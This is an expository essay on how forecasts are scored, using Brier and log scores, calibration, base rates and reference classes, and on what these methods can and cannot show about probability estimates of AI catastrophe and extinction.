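The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the average over many questions lies between 0 and 1. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason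 to say anything except what they thought. His original version added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice the modern ones.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the same two cases it is 0.11 and 2.30. Lower scores are again better, but the log score has no upper limit, which matters for catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 1% and another who said one in a million get Brier scores of 0.98 and almost 1, but log scores of 4.6 and 13.8. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite log score, which no later forecasts can offset.

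Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose you think an event has probability q but you report f. Your expected Brier score is:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

Your answer doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (f − q)² is zero only if f equals q, so your expected score is lowest when you report what you believe. If you believe the probability is 10%, you expect to score 0.09 by saying 10%, 0.10 by saying 0% and 0.25 by saying 50%. The expected log score, −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f), is also lowest when f equals q. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule with this property "strictly proper" in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

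Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the score were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring, so that lower is better. Someone who believes 10% would expect a score of 0.18 by saying 10% but only 0.10 by saying 0%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that anyone whose belief is below 50% does best under this rule by answering 0%. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 40% would therefore both have reason to give the same answer.

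Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the log score encourages inflated estimates of AI risk. They argue that because it penalizes people so severely for dismissing something that happens, a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the high end. This is correct for someone who applies the worst-case rule to a range without weights. If the range is 1% to 30%, an answer of 30% has the best worst-case expected score. But someone who can weight the range should report the mean. If they give 86% weight to a risk of 1% and 14% to a risk of 30%, the mean is about 5%. The expected log score, where lower is better, is then 0.20 for an answer of 5%, 0.24 for 1% and 0.40 for 30%.

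### Which coin toss?

People use "coin toss" for at least two baselines. One is to answer 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on every question (lower is better). The other is to toss a coin and answer 0% or 100% depending on how it lands, which averages 0.5 because half the answers score 0 and half score 1. A pundit who only says yes or no and is right 70% of the time scores 0.30, which beats the second baseline but not the first.

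Researchers' labels are confusing because they use "random" for two different baselines. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls 0.25 the "random baseline", but that is the score for always saying 50%, not for guessing at random. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the score of a "random predictor" as about 1/3, which is the average for someone who picks a probability at random between 0 and 1.

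### Beating a coin when few events happen

Suppose a test covers 100 possible events, and 12 of them happen. A forecaster gives a 40% chance to 20 of the events, 8 of which happen, and a 5% chance to the other 80, 4 of which happen. The squared gaps between the forecasts and the outcomes add up to 8 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.9025 + 76 × 0.0025 = 8.6, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.086.

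| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Always 0% | 0.12 | Infinite |
| Always 12% | 0.106 | 0.37 |
| The forecaster | 0.086 | 0.29 |

A skill score is the proportion by which a forecast improves on a baseline's score. The forecaster's skill score is 66% (1 − 0.086/0.25) against always saying 50%, but only 19% against always saying the base rate of 12%. When events are rare, beating a coin toss shows little more than that the forecaster knows they are rare. Always saying 12% scores 58% against the coin toss without distinguishing between questions, and always saying 0% scores 52%.

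Base rates like this occur in real tests. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analyzed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 questions came true, which is also 12%. The organizers had chosen plausible candidates, such as Pakistan and Iran. If they had asked about all roughly 200 countries in both years, the same five would have been about 1% of the questions, and always saying 0% would have scored 95% better than the coin. How impressive a win over the coin looks therefore depends largely on who chooses the questions.

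The Brier Index has the same weakness. It is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, so always saying 50% gets 50% and perfect foresight gets 100%. In the example, the forecaster gets 70.7%, but always saying 12% gets 67.5%. Kučinskas and colleagues, who introduced it, say that it rewards honest answers as the Brier score does. One reader noticed that on a single question the index is just 1 minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards an answer of 0% or 100%. This problem fades as the number of questions grows.

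Skill scores can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an organizer calculated a separate skill score for each question against a baseline of 12%, then averaged them. A forecaster who believed 10% would do best by saying about 0.2%. When an event doesn't happen, the baseline's score is tiny, so lowering the forecast produces a large relative gain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper. If the organizer instead compares overall average Brier scores, as in the earlier example, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent questions.

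### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score mixes two abilities: stating probabilities that match how often events happen, and telling likely events from unlikely ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

The calculation of each part starts by grouping questions that received the same probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the questions. Resolution is the squared gap between that share and the overall base rate, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it depends only on the questions.

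The next table adds an overconfident forecaster, who sorts the questions into the same groups of 20 and 80 but gives them probabilities of 70% and 1%.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.144 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Always 12% | 0 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.106 |
| The forecaster | 0 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.086 |
| The overconfident forecaster | 0.019 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.105 |

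The original forecaster beats the coin by 0.164. Of that, 0.144 comes from the coin's poor calibration, and anyone who knew the base rate could have gained that much. The remaining 0.020 comes from knowing which events were more likely. The overconfident forecaster has the same knowledge but loses almost all the benefit by exaggerating.

Exaggeration is fairly easy to correct with a long enough record. You replace each stated probability with the share of events that happened when the forecaster stated it, so 70% might become 40% and 1% might become 5%. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that this improves the Brier score by exactly the calibration error. The corrected forecast then beats the base rate by exactly the resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that this kind of statistical correction can't improve resolution. If a forecaster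 gives the same probability to events that happen and events that don't, the correction will still give them the same probability.

Brier found forecasters who could tell when rain was more likely but exaggerated the difference. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained 7% of the time when they gave rain less than a 20% chance, but only half the time when they gave it at least 80%. He suggested that they adjust their probability scale. Nobody can adjust forecasts of AI catastrophe this way, because there are no past cases to show that somebody's 1% should be 5%.

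Decisions depend on calibration as well as resolution. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 2%, a government relying on the overconfident forecaster's 1% would decline it on 80 questions where the true rate was 5%. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns for this reason that a good Brier score doesn't show that people can take the probabilities at face value. Good calibration isn't enough either, and a review by Open Philanthropy gives the example of someone who forecasts a 50% chance of heads on every flip of a fair coin, which is very well calibrated but useless.

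### Is 50% the neutral answer?

Always forecasting 50% guarantees a Brier score of 0.25, while any other fixed forecast risks a worse score. But a forecast that limits the worst score isn't necessarily what a person who knows nothing should believe.

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a blog post, argues that total ignorance calls for a probability of 50%, because if someone asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you have no more reason to say yes than no. It replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility" because nobody can foresee such radical change. The post objects that anyone who gives a number other than 50% needs a reason, and that uncertainty alone isn't one.

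The old principle of indifference tells people to give equal probabilities to possibilities they have no reason to distinguish. But the probabilities then depend on how people divide the possibilities. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of course notes, gives the example of an object of unknown color. The object is either red or not red, so indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each, so the three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

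AI forecasts face the same difficulty. Giving each listed outcome an equal chance puts catastrophe at 50% if the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but at two in three if they are "extinction", "permanent disempowerment" and "neither". The list can also affect a baseline, such as the "dart-throwing chimp" in Tetlock's earlier studies, which picked among the listed answers at random and was compared with experts. The chimp predicts a change in a country's borders two-thirds of the time if the answers are "stay the same", "expand" and "contract", but only half the time if they are "change" and "no change".

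Treating every value of a quantity as equally likely can also give conflicting probabilities. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube's side is at most 1 cm is 1/2. But such a cube has a volume of at most 1 cubic centimeter out of a possible 8, so if every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

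Counting scenarios can also make a danger look tiny. In the blog post's example, astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching. Someone lists a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is killing everyone, and concludes that the risk is 1%. A longer list would bring the figure below 0.5%. The reasoning fails, according to the post, because the scenarios aren't equally likely or equally specific. The same objection applies to 50%, since "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" aren't equally likely just because there are two of them. AI also differs from bloxors in that we know something about it. The coin is a convenient baseline, but we shouldn't treat it as the opinion of an unbiased person.

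### Laplace's rule of succession

A base rate is no easier to find for something that has never happened. The simplest estimate is zero, but three safe years would hardly prove that a fourth must be safe. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered an alternative, the rule of succession. If an event has happened in s of n trials, its probability on the next trial is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. This works like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Before any trials, it gives 50%, the same as the principle of indifference.

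Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applies the rule to human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers had been trying to build it since 1956. After 64 years without success, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance within the following 16 years.

Davidson thinks the 20% is too high. In 1956 the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, because it starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. Counting each month as a trial, with no other change, would have raised that to 99%. He prefers to start with a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, based on how often ambitious research succeeds. Starting at 1 in 300 lowers the 20% to 4%. After also counting trials by research effort and computing power, he settles on about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His method deliberately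 leaves out any evidence of how close researchers are to AGI.

A forecaster can also apply Laplace's rule to catastrophe. After n years without the event, the rule gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) that it happens within the next m years. Humanity has not gone extinct in any year so far, so n depends on the year the forecaster starts counting from.

| Start of the count | Years without extinction by the end of 2026 | Chance of extinction by the end of 2050 |
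|---|---|---|
| Appearance of *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 | 0.008% |
| Start of AI research, 1956 | 70 | 25% |
| Release of ChatGPT, late 2022 | 4 | 83% |

Counting in months instead of years changes the 25% by less than a percentage point, because the long record outweighs the imaginary observations. The start date changes the answer ten-thousandfold, and the rule gives no basis for choosing one. Someone who starts in 1956 or 2022 assumes that the safe years before then are no evidence about the danger from AI, while someone who starts with the first humans assumes that AI hasn't changed the risk.

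### Choosing a reference class

Choosing the start date is one case of the more general problem of choosing a reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate a base rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that any event belongs to many such groups, which give different probabilities.

The blog post gives an extreme example about AI. About a hundred major inventions have appeared since the start of agriculture, and none killed everyone. A more intelligent species has also arisen from an older human-like one about a dozen times, and by the post's account the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time. The base rate is about 0% in the first class and about 100% in the second. Laplace's rule still gives 1/102, or 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or 93%, for the species. Neither class matches AI well, because most inventions couldn't make plans of their own and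 the older species did not design and test their successors. People on the forum LessWrong call this argument "reference class tennis" and advise against engaging in it.

The choice of comparison cases matters less in some fields. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses. Comparisons are harder to find for political events, such as Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the euro, which no country had left by 2015. A forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

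*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates two versions of the reference class problem. The metaphysical version arises only for people who think each event has a single true probability, so that at most one reference class can be right. The epistemic version, how to choose a class, arises for everyone. The choice can matter less in a forecasting test, because the organizers can use a baseline from each of several classes and see which scores best. They can do this for cyberattacks or AI incidents, where there are new outcomes to score every year, but not for extinction.

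### A fair test of a risk model

To test a risk model before a catastrophe, its builders have to turn it into forecasts of observable outcomes. A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, should give probabilities for next year's reported losses or number of attacks. The builders and their critics should agree on the questions, the baselines and the score before anyone knows the results. Otherwise either side can later pick whichever ones favor it.

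Each question needs a deadline and a named source for the answer. One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, dated July 1, 2026, is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will be above 0.6%. Its source is the Office for National Statistics release of August 13. Open Philanthropy's review includes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can score it without a definition of "reliable".

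Neither side should choose the questions by hand. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing test of AI forecasters that draws questions at random from a large bank and includes only those with no known answer when the forecasts are due. A test on past events gives faster results, but builders may have adjusted their model to fit those events, and a language model may have been trained on text about them.

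The model and its baselines must answer the same questions, because some questions are much harder than others. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench now compares superforecasters' 2024 answers with AI systems' answers to different questions. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the comparison then depends on the adjustment being right. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but it is right that comparing answers to the same questions would give stronger evidence.

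A forecaster also shouldn't gain by skipping hard questions. ForecastBench requires an answer to every question and fills in 50% for missing answers to questions based on datasets. In a test where 12% of events happen, this would be a heavy penalty, since forecasting 12% every time would give less than half the average error. For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench fills in the crowd's forecast instead, which penalizes skipping far less.

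A useful set of baselines would include:

- **Always 50%**, which a model should beat easily.
- **No change**, which gives 0% to any departure from the present situation. With log scores it needs a small positive number instead, and Tetlock and colleagues used 1%.
- **The base rate**, from one or more reference classes chosen in advance.
- **The trend**, which extends past growth or decline. A trend line gives only one value, so the organizers should use its past errors to turn it into probabilities.

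The base rate should come from information available when the forecasts were made. Tetlock and colleagues used the share of events that later happened, which no one could have known in advance, and they acknowledge that this gave the baseline an unfair advantage. In the 100-question example, a base rate estimated from earlier records might have been 20% instead of 12%. The baseline's score would then be 0.112, and the forecaster's skill score would be 23% instead of 19%.

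Trends can matter more. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score for quantities that works much like the Brier score and is measured in degrees. The forecasts scored 0.138, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that used the temperatures of the whole period, which gives a skill score of 37%. But summers were getting warmer, and a baseline that took account of the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18, which lowers the skill score to 23%. Many measures of AI use and ability have also been rising quickly, so a model that only extends the trend could easily beat a long-run average.

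Finally, the result needs an error bar. The organizers should subtract the forecaster's score from the baseline's on each question, then average the differences. Because both are scored on the same questions, this removes much of the luck that comes from hard or easy ones. In the 100-question example, the forecaster's lead over the coin is 0.164, give or take 0.039 at the usual 95% level. The lead over the base rate is 0.020, give or take 0.025, so it could be due to luck. A hundred questions are enough to show that this forecaster beats a coin but too few to show a lead over the base rate, and rarer events need many more.

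That calculation treats the questions as independent, which they often aren't. The five changes in nuclear status came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were in both the 1988 and the 1997 sets. Questions about AI could be even more closely connected, since many depend on how quickly the technology improves. In a year of rapid progress, a model that assumes rapid progress might win on fifty questions for the same reason. The organizers should group related questions and calculate the error bar from the differences between groups, even if this leaves them with only a few independent results.

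## Judging forecasts of rare events

A forecast of extinction by 2100 will produce one result at most. Suppose the century ends and AI hasn't killed everyone. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, so the two groups gave this outcome chances of 97% and 99.62%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.97, which is hardly any evidence. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the experts' estimate a 49.3% chance instead of 50%.

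The next table compares several forecasts with the superforecasters' 0.38%. A ratio above 1 counts in a forecast's favor, and one below 1 counts against it.

| Forecast of extinction | Chance it gave to no extinction | Ratio if no extinction | Ratio if extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 132 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.80 | 53 |
| 3% | 97% | 0.97 | 7.9 |
| 0.38% | 99.62% | 1 | 1 |
| One in a million | 99.9999% | 1.004 | 0.0003 |

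A century without a catastrophe would favor either group's median over the coin toss's 50% forecast by a factor of almost two. But it would take about 112 such periods, each with its own independent risk, to favor 0.38% over 3% by twenty to one.

High forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test. Marcus Williams reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If three years passed with no regulation, coordinated slowdown or extinction, the evidence would favor a skeptic's forecast over his by more than three to one, because he gave survival a 30% chance under those conditions and the skeptic gave it nearly 100%.

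### Evidence that nobody would see

Extinction would be about eight times as likely under the experts' 3% forecast as under the superforecasters' 0.38%, so it would favor the experts, but no one would survive to score the forecasts. If 1,000 planets like ours each had a true 3% risk, about 970 would survive. On each of those, a 0.38% forecast would get a log score of 0.004 and a 3% forecast would get 0.030. Lower is better, so the 0.38% forecast would look better to every survivor. Across all 1,000 planets, the 3% forecast would have the better average, 0.13 against 0.17, but only because the average includes the 30 or so planets where everyone died.

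So if anyone is alive to score forecasts of extinction, the lowest forecast always has the best score. A forecaster who cared only about that score should answer 0%, whatever they believed. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, found that 7 of 163 forecasters gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. If AI did cause extinction, their log scores would be infinitely bad, but nobody would be alive to calculate them. The problem is much smaller for catastrophes that leave most people alive, since the survivors could score the forecasts.

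Some researchers think the same problem distorts what we can learn from history. We could never look back on our own extinction, so our long survival may not be evidence that the risk is low. On this view, counting past catastrophes underestimates the risk, and the error grows as the catastrophe becomes harder to survive. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains this idea and then argues against it.

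The error is probably small for natural risks. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 every year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have been about one in ten.

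Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then assumed that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or writing, before it can study its own past. Even if that step normally took billions of years, their upper limits on the risk less than doubled. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species to pass the step would have done so early and would have a short history, but ours is long. The reasoning fails if the step always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which they consider implausible. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, also denies that our inability to observe past extinctions biases the historical record.

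None of this helps much with AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their limits don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced.

### Two forecasters and a trillion questions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record on other questions could expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster must answer about a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of the better average score.

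The numbers are huge because G is nearly as good as F. Their forecasts differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and even then only slightly. If G's minimum is ε, F's average lead per question is about ε²/4 under the log score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. For a minimum of 1%, those leads are 0.000025 and 0.00000033.

Luck has a far larger effect, since even F can't know whether a 50% event will happen. The standard deviation of F's score on a single question is about 0.5 under the log score and 0.2 under the Brier score. For a 95% chance of finishing ahead, F's lead must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages. The number of questions each must answer is therefore:

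N = 2 × (1.645 × standard deviation / lead)²

This gives about 2 billion questions for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor used a rougher calculation that ignored constant factors, so their number for the log score is about twenty times too low, while their number for the Brier score is about right.

If F and G instead answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores on one question is only about 0.005 under the log score and 0.000058 under the Brier score. The factor of 2 in the formula also disappears, because the formula now uses one set of differences instead of two separate averages. F then needs about 110,000 questions under the log score and about 80,000 under the Brier score.

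Most of those questions are still useless because F and G agree on them. An organizer could keep only the questions that G answers with 1%, which are the ones where G may be exaggerating.

| Test | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, recalculated | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
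| Same questions, only those where G says 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well they handle rare events. The 2022 tournament had only 45 shorter-range questions, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with one of the tournament's organizers. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

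### Three hundred rare events

Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. In the last row of the table, the true probabilities average 0.5%, so G is typically wrong by only a factor of two. If the events were really one in a million, 300 questions would probably be enough to show that G's forecasts were too high. If 1% were the correct probability for each of 300 independent events, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none happens, 1% was probably too high.

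Drug companies use the same arithmetic for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of three", under which the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a side effect's risk is 3/n if none of n patients has had it. For 300 patients, that is 1%. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true risk may be far lower.

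Testing a forecast of 0.1% this way takes about 3,000 events, and testing a forecast of one in a million takes about 3 million. Underestimates are much easier to catch. If a forecaster gives one in a million to each of 300 independent events that each have a true probability of 1%, there is a 95% chance that at least one happens, while the forecasts imply a chance of only 0.03%.

A lack of reported events is evidence that they are rare only if someone would have noticed them. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. This is better evidence that burglary is rare if reporting covers 99% of the population than if it covers 10%. Similarly, a low count of AI incidents could mean that there were few or that companies hid them.

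Ordinary forecasting tournaments don't supply 300 events comparable to an AI catastrophe. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) observes that forecasters have proved useful mainly on events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the research on superforecasters aimed to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions whose answers would be known soon. They were replying to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had accused the research of claiming to assess extreme risks. They consider the two programs complementary: tournaments try to catch real events with few false alarms, while Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disaster.

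*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a response to that reply, argues that tournaments are incompatible with the methods for assessing extreme risks. A yes-or-no question leaves out how bad the event could be. For example, two hazards may each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. When the toll passes a million, it might average 1.5 million for a hazard with a thin tail and 11 million for one with a very fat tail. A forecaster who says 1% for both is right both times but misses a sevenfold difference in expected deaths. The objection is weaker for extinction, where everyone dies, than for a threshold such as the death of a tenth of humanity.

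Some rare AI events do have comparable trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats each query to a model as having its own probability of producing a particular harmful output. The researchers forecast what fraction of queries would exceed a chosen probability once the model was in use, by extrapolating from the highest-probability queries in a test set where none exceeded it. Their average error on a logarithmic scale was between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 3.31 to 4.04 for a method that assumed the logarithms were normally distributed.

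Forecasts like these can show whether someone exaggerates the risk of a harmful answer. An AI catastrophe also depends on what people do with the answer, whether anyone stops them, and how future systems behave. There are no repeated trials of all these together. A forecaster who overstated the risk of hundreds of rare AI incidents would deserve less trust about catastrophe, but nobody knows how much less.

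### Do scoring rules reward exaggeration?

Forecasters who can weight the probabilities in their range do best under the log score by reporting the weighted mean, so the score doesn't encourage them to inflate their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a footnote but object that the median might be closer to what we intuitively mean by a person's true belief.

The mean and median of a forecaster's estimates for a rare event can be far apart. A forecaster who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20% has a median of 0.1% and a mean of about 2.1%. If the forecaster answers 1,000 unrelated questions like this and has weighted the possibilities correctly, about 21 of the events will happen, which matches the mean, while the median would predict only one. So reporting the mean doesn't exaggerate the risk overall, even though it is too high on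 nine questions out of ten.

But if all 1,000 events shared the same unknown risk, either about one or about 200 would happen. One such test couldn't show whether 2.1% had been a sensible answer. Estimates of AI catastrophe are closer to this case, because many possible routes to catastrophe depend on how hard advanced AI is to control.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* makes the opposite complaint, that current metrics don't penalize forecasters enough for ignoring extreme risks. This is a fair criticism of the Brier score, which gives almost the same score to forecasts of 0% and 1% when the event happens, but it doesn't apply to the log score.

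Neither complaint explains the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction by 2100. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the organizers offered money for accuracy on the short-range questions, under a proper scoring rule. On the long-range questions, they asked people for their own beliefs without any reward, and separately asked them to predict what others would say. The log score therefore gave the experts no direct reason to raise their 3% estimate.

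Rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts creates a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants could start from the tournament's medians, which are now public, and make only small changes. The estimates might then move closer together even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

### Asking about very small probabilities

A 1% forecast means little if the forecaster can't tell 1% from one in a million. Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that people usually treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance of happening, but overestimate their probability when asked about them.

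The almost million-fold change in college graduates' estimates of AI risk came from the institute's own survey. The graduates' median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were at first 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. After they saw the odds of eight or ten other events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, the medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. In a population of eight billion, the median for AI implies 160 million expected deaths before they saw those odds and about 270 after.

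The lower answers aren't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest odds still on it. Karger said they might have a poor sense of small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't yet repeated the experiment with superforecasters or AI experts.

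People also disagree about which probabilities count as small. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure would have to be about a thousand times lower to count as optimistic.

Researchers can test which way of asking works best on rare events whose frequency they already know. Karger demonstrated this with his interviewer, who first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the correct answer is around 1 in 50,000. One good guess proves little. His collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment that compared methods in the same way. Early results from a few hundred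 people suggested that some methods produce more accurate answers, though Karger didn't know whether this would hold up.

Forecasters who accurately estimate the risk of death by lightning may not do as well on AI extinction, which, unlike lightning, has no known base rate. Karger suggests working up to harder questions in stages, for example by asking what the risk of being killed by lightning will be 50 years from now, when technology may have changed it. Morris describes plans to test top forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers can determine the true probabilities, and to check whether the forecasters' answers about tiny risks contradict one another.

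The results could affect policy because some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower estimate as if it were the higher one. For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, that would raise the expected number of deaths from 80 to 80,000, enough to justify much more expensive precautions.

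## How accurate forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead have been

A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 covers 24 years, but most of the evidence that people can forecast well comes from much shorter periods. In the Good Judgment Project, where Tetlock's team found the first superforecasters, most forecasts were for one to six months ahead. On one measure of accuracy, ordinary participants did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Open Philanthropy considers this at least compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but the data stop at about 375 days.

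Tetlock wrote of his earlier research that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". People sometimes cite this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Open Philanthropy looked up the scores and found a smaller gap than its reviewer had assumed between forecasts for one or two years ahead and those for mostly three to five years ahead. Neither set of scores covers forecasts anywhere near 25 years ahead.

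### Nuclear powers and national borders

Tetlock and colleagues have since scored forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead that 13 people made in 1988 and another 34 made in 1997. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group were experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group were experts on border disputes and secession. People counted as experts in 1997 only if they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. The others were well-educated generalists.

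In each year, the forecasters considered 21 candidates that might declare themselves nuclear powers. Most had a weapons program, had abandoned one, or could plausibly build a bomb. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions that an attentive newspaper reader could imagine. Nine of those changes happened within 25 years, including the breakup of Sudan and a change in the border between Russia and Ukraine. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters some chance of success.

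Forecasters spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, or roughly a minute per answer for 21 candidates and three periods. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and they had to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero. This hardly affects the Brier scores, but a zero could mean 4% or one in a million. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk, which were the median extinction forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters, respectively, in the 2022 tournament.

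The table averages the Brier scores over all three periods (lower is better). The last two columns give the skill scores.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Score for always giving the base rate | Skill against the base rate | Skill against always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, experts | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% | 86% |
| Nuclear status, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% | 77% |
| Borders, experts | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% | 61% |
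| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% | 63% |

The two nuclear baselines differ slightly because the groups didn't answer the same mix of questions. Everyone beat the coin toss easily, but answering 0% to every question would have done so too. Measured against the base rate, the nuclear experts had more than twice the skill of the generalists. On borders, the experts scored slightly worse than the generalists, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

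The nuclear experts did better because they were better at telling countries apart. Both groups had very little calibration error, but the experts' resolution was twice as high. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentaries on the study, list the average 25-year forecasts:

| Candidate | Experts | Others | Declared itself a nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
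| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
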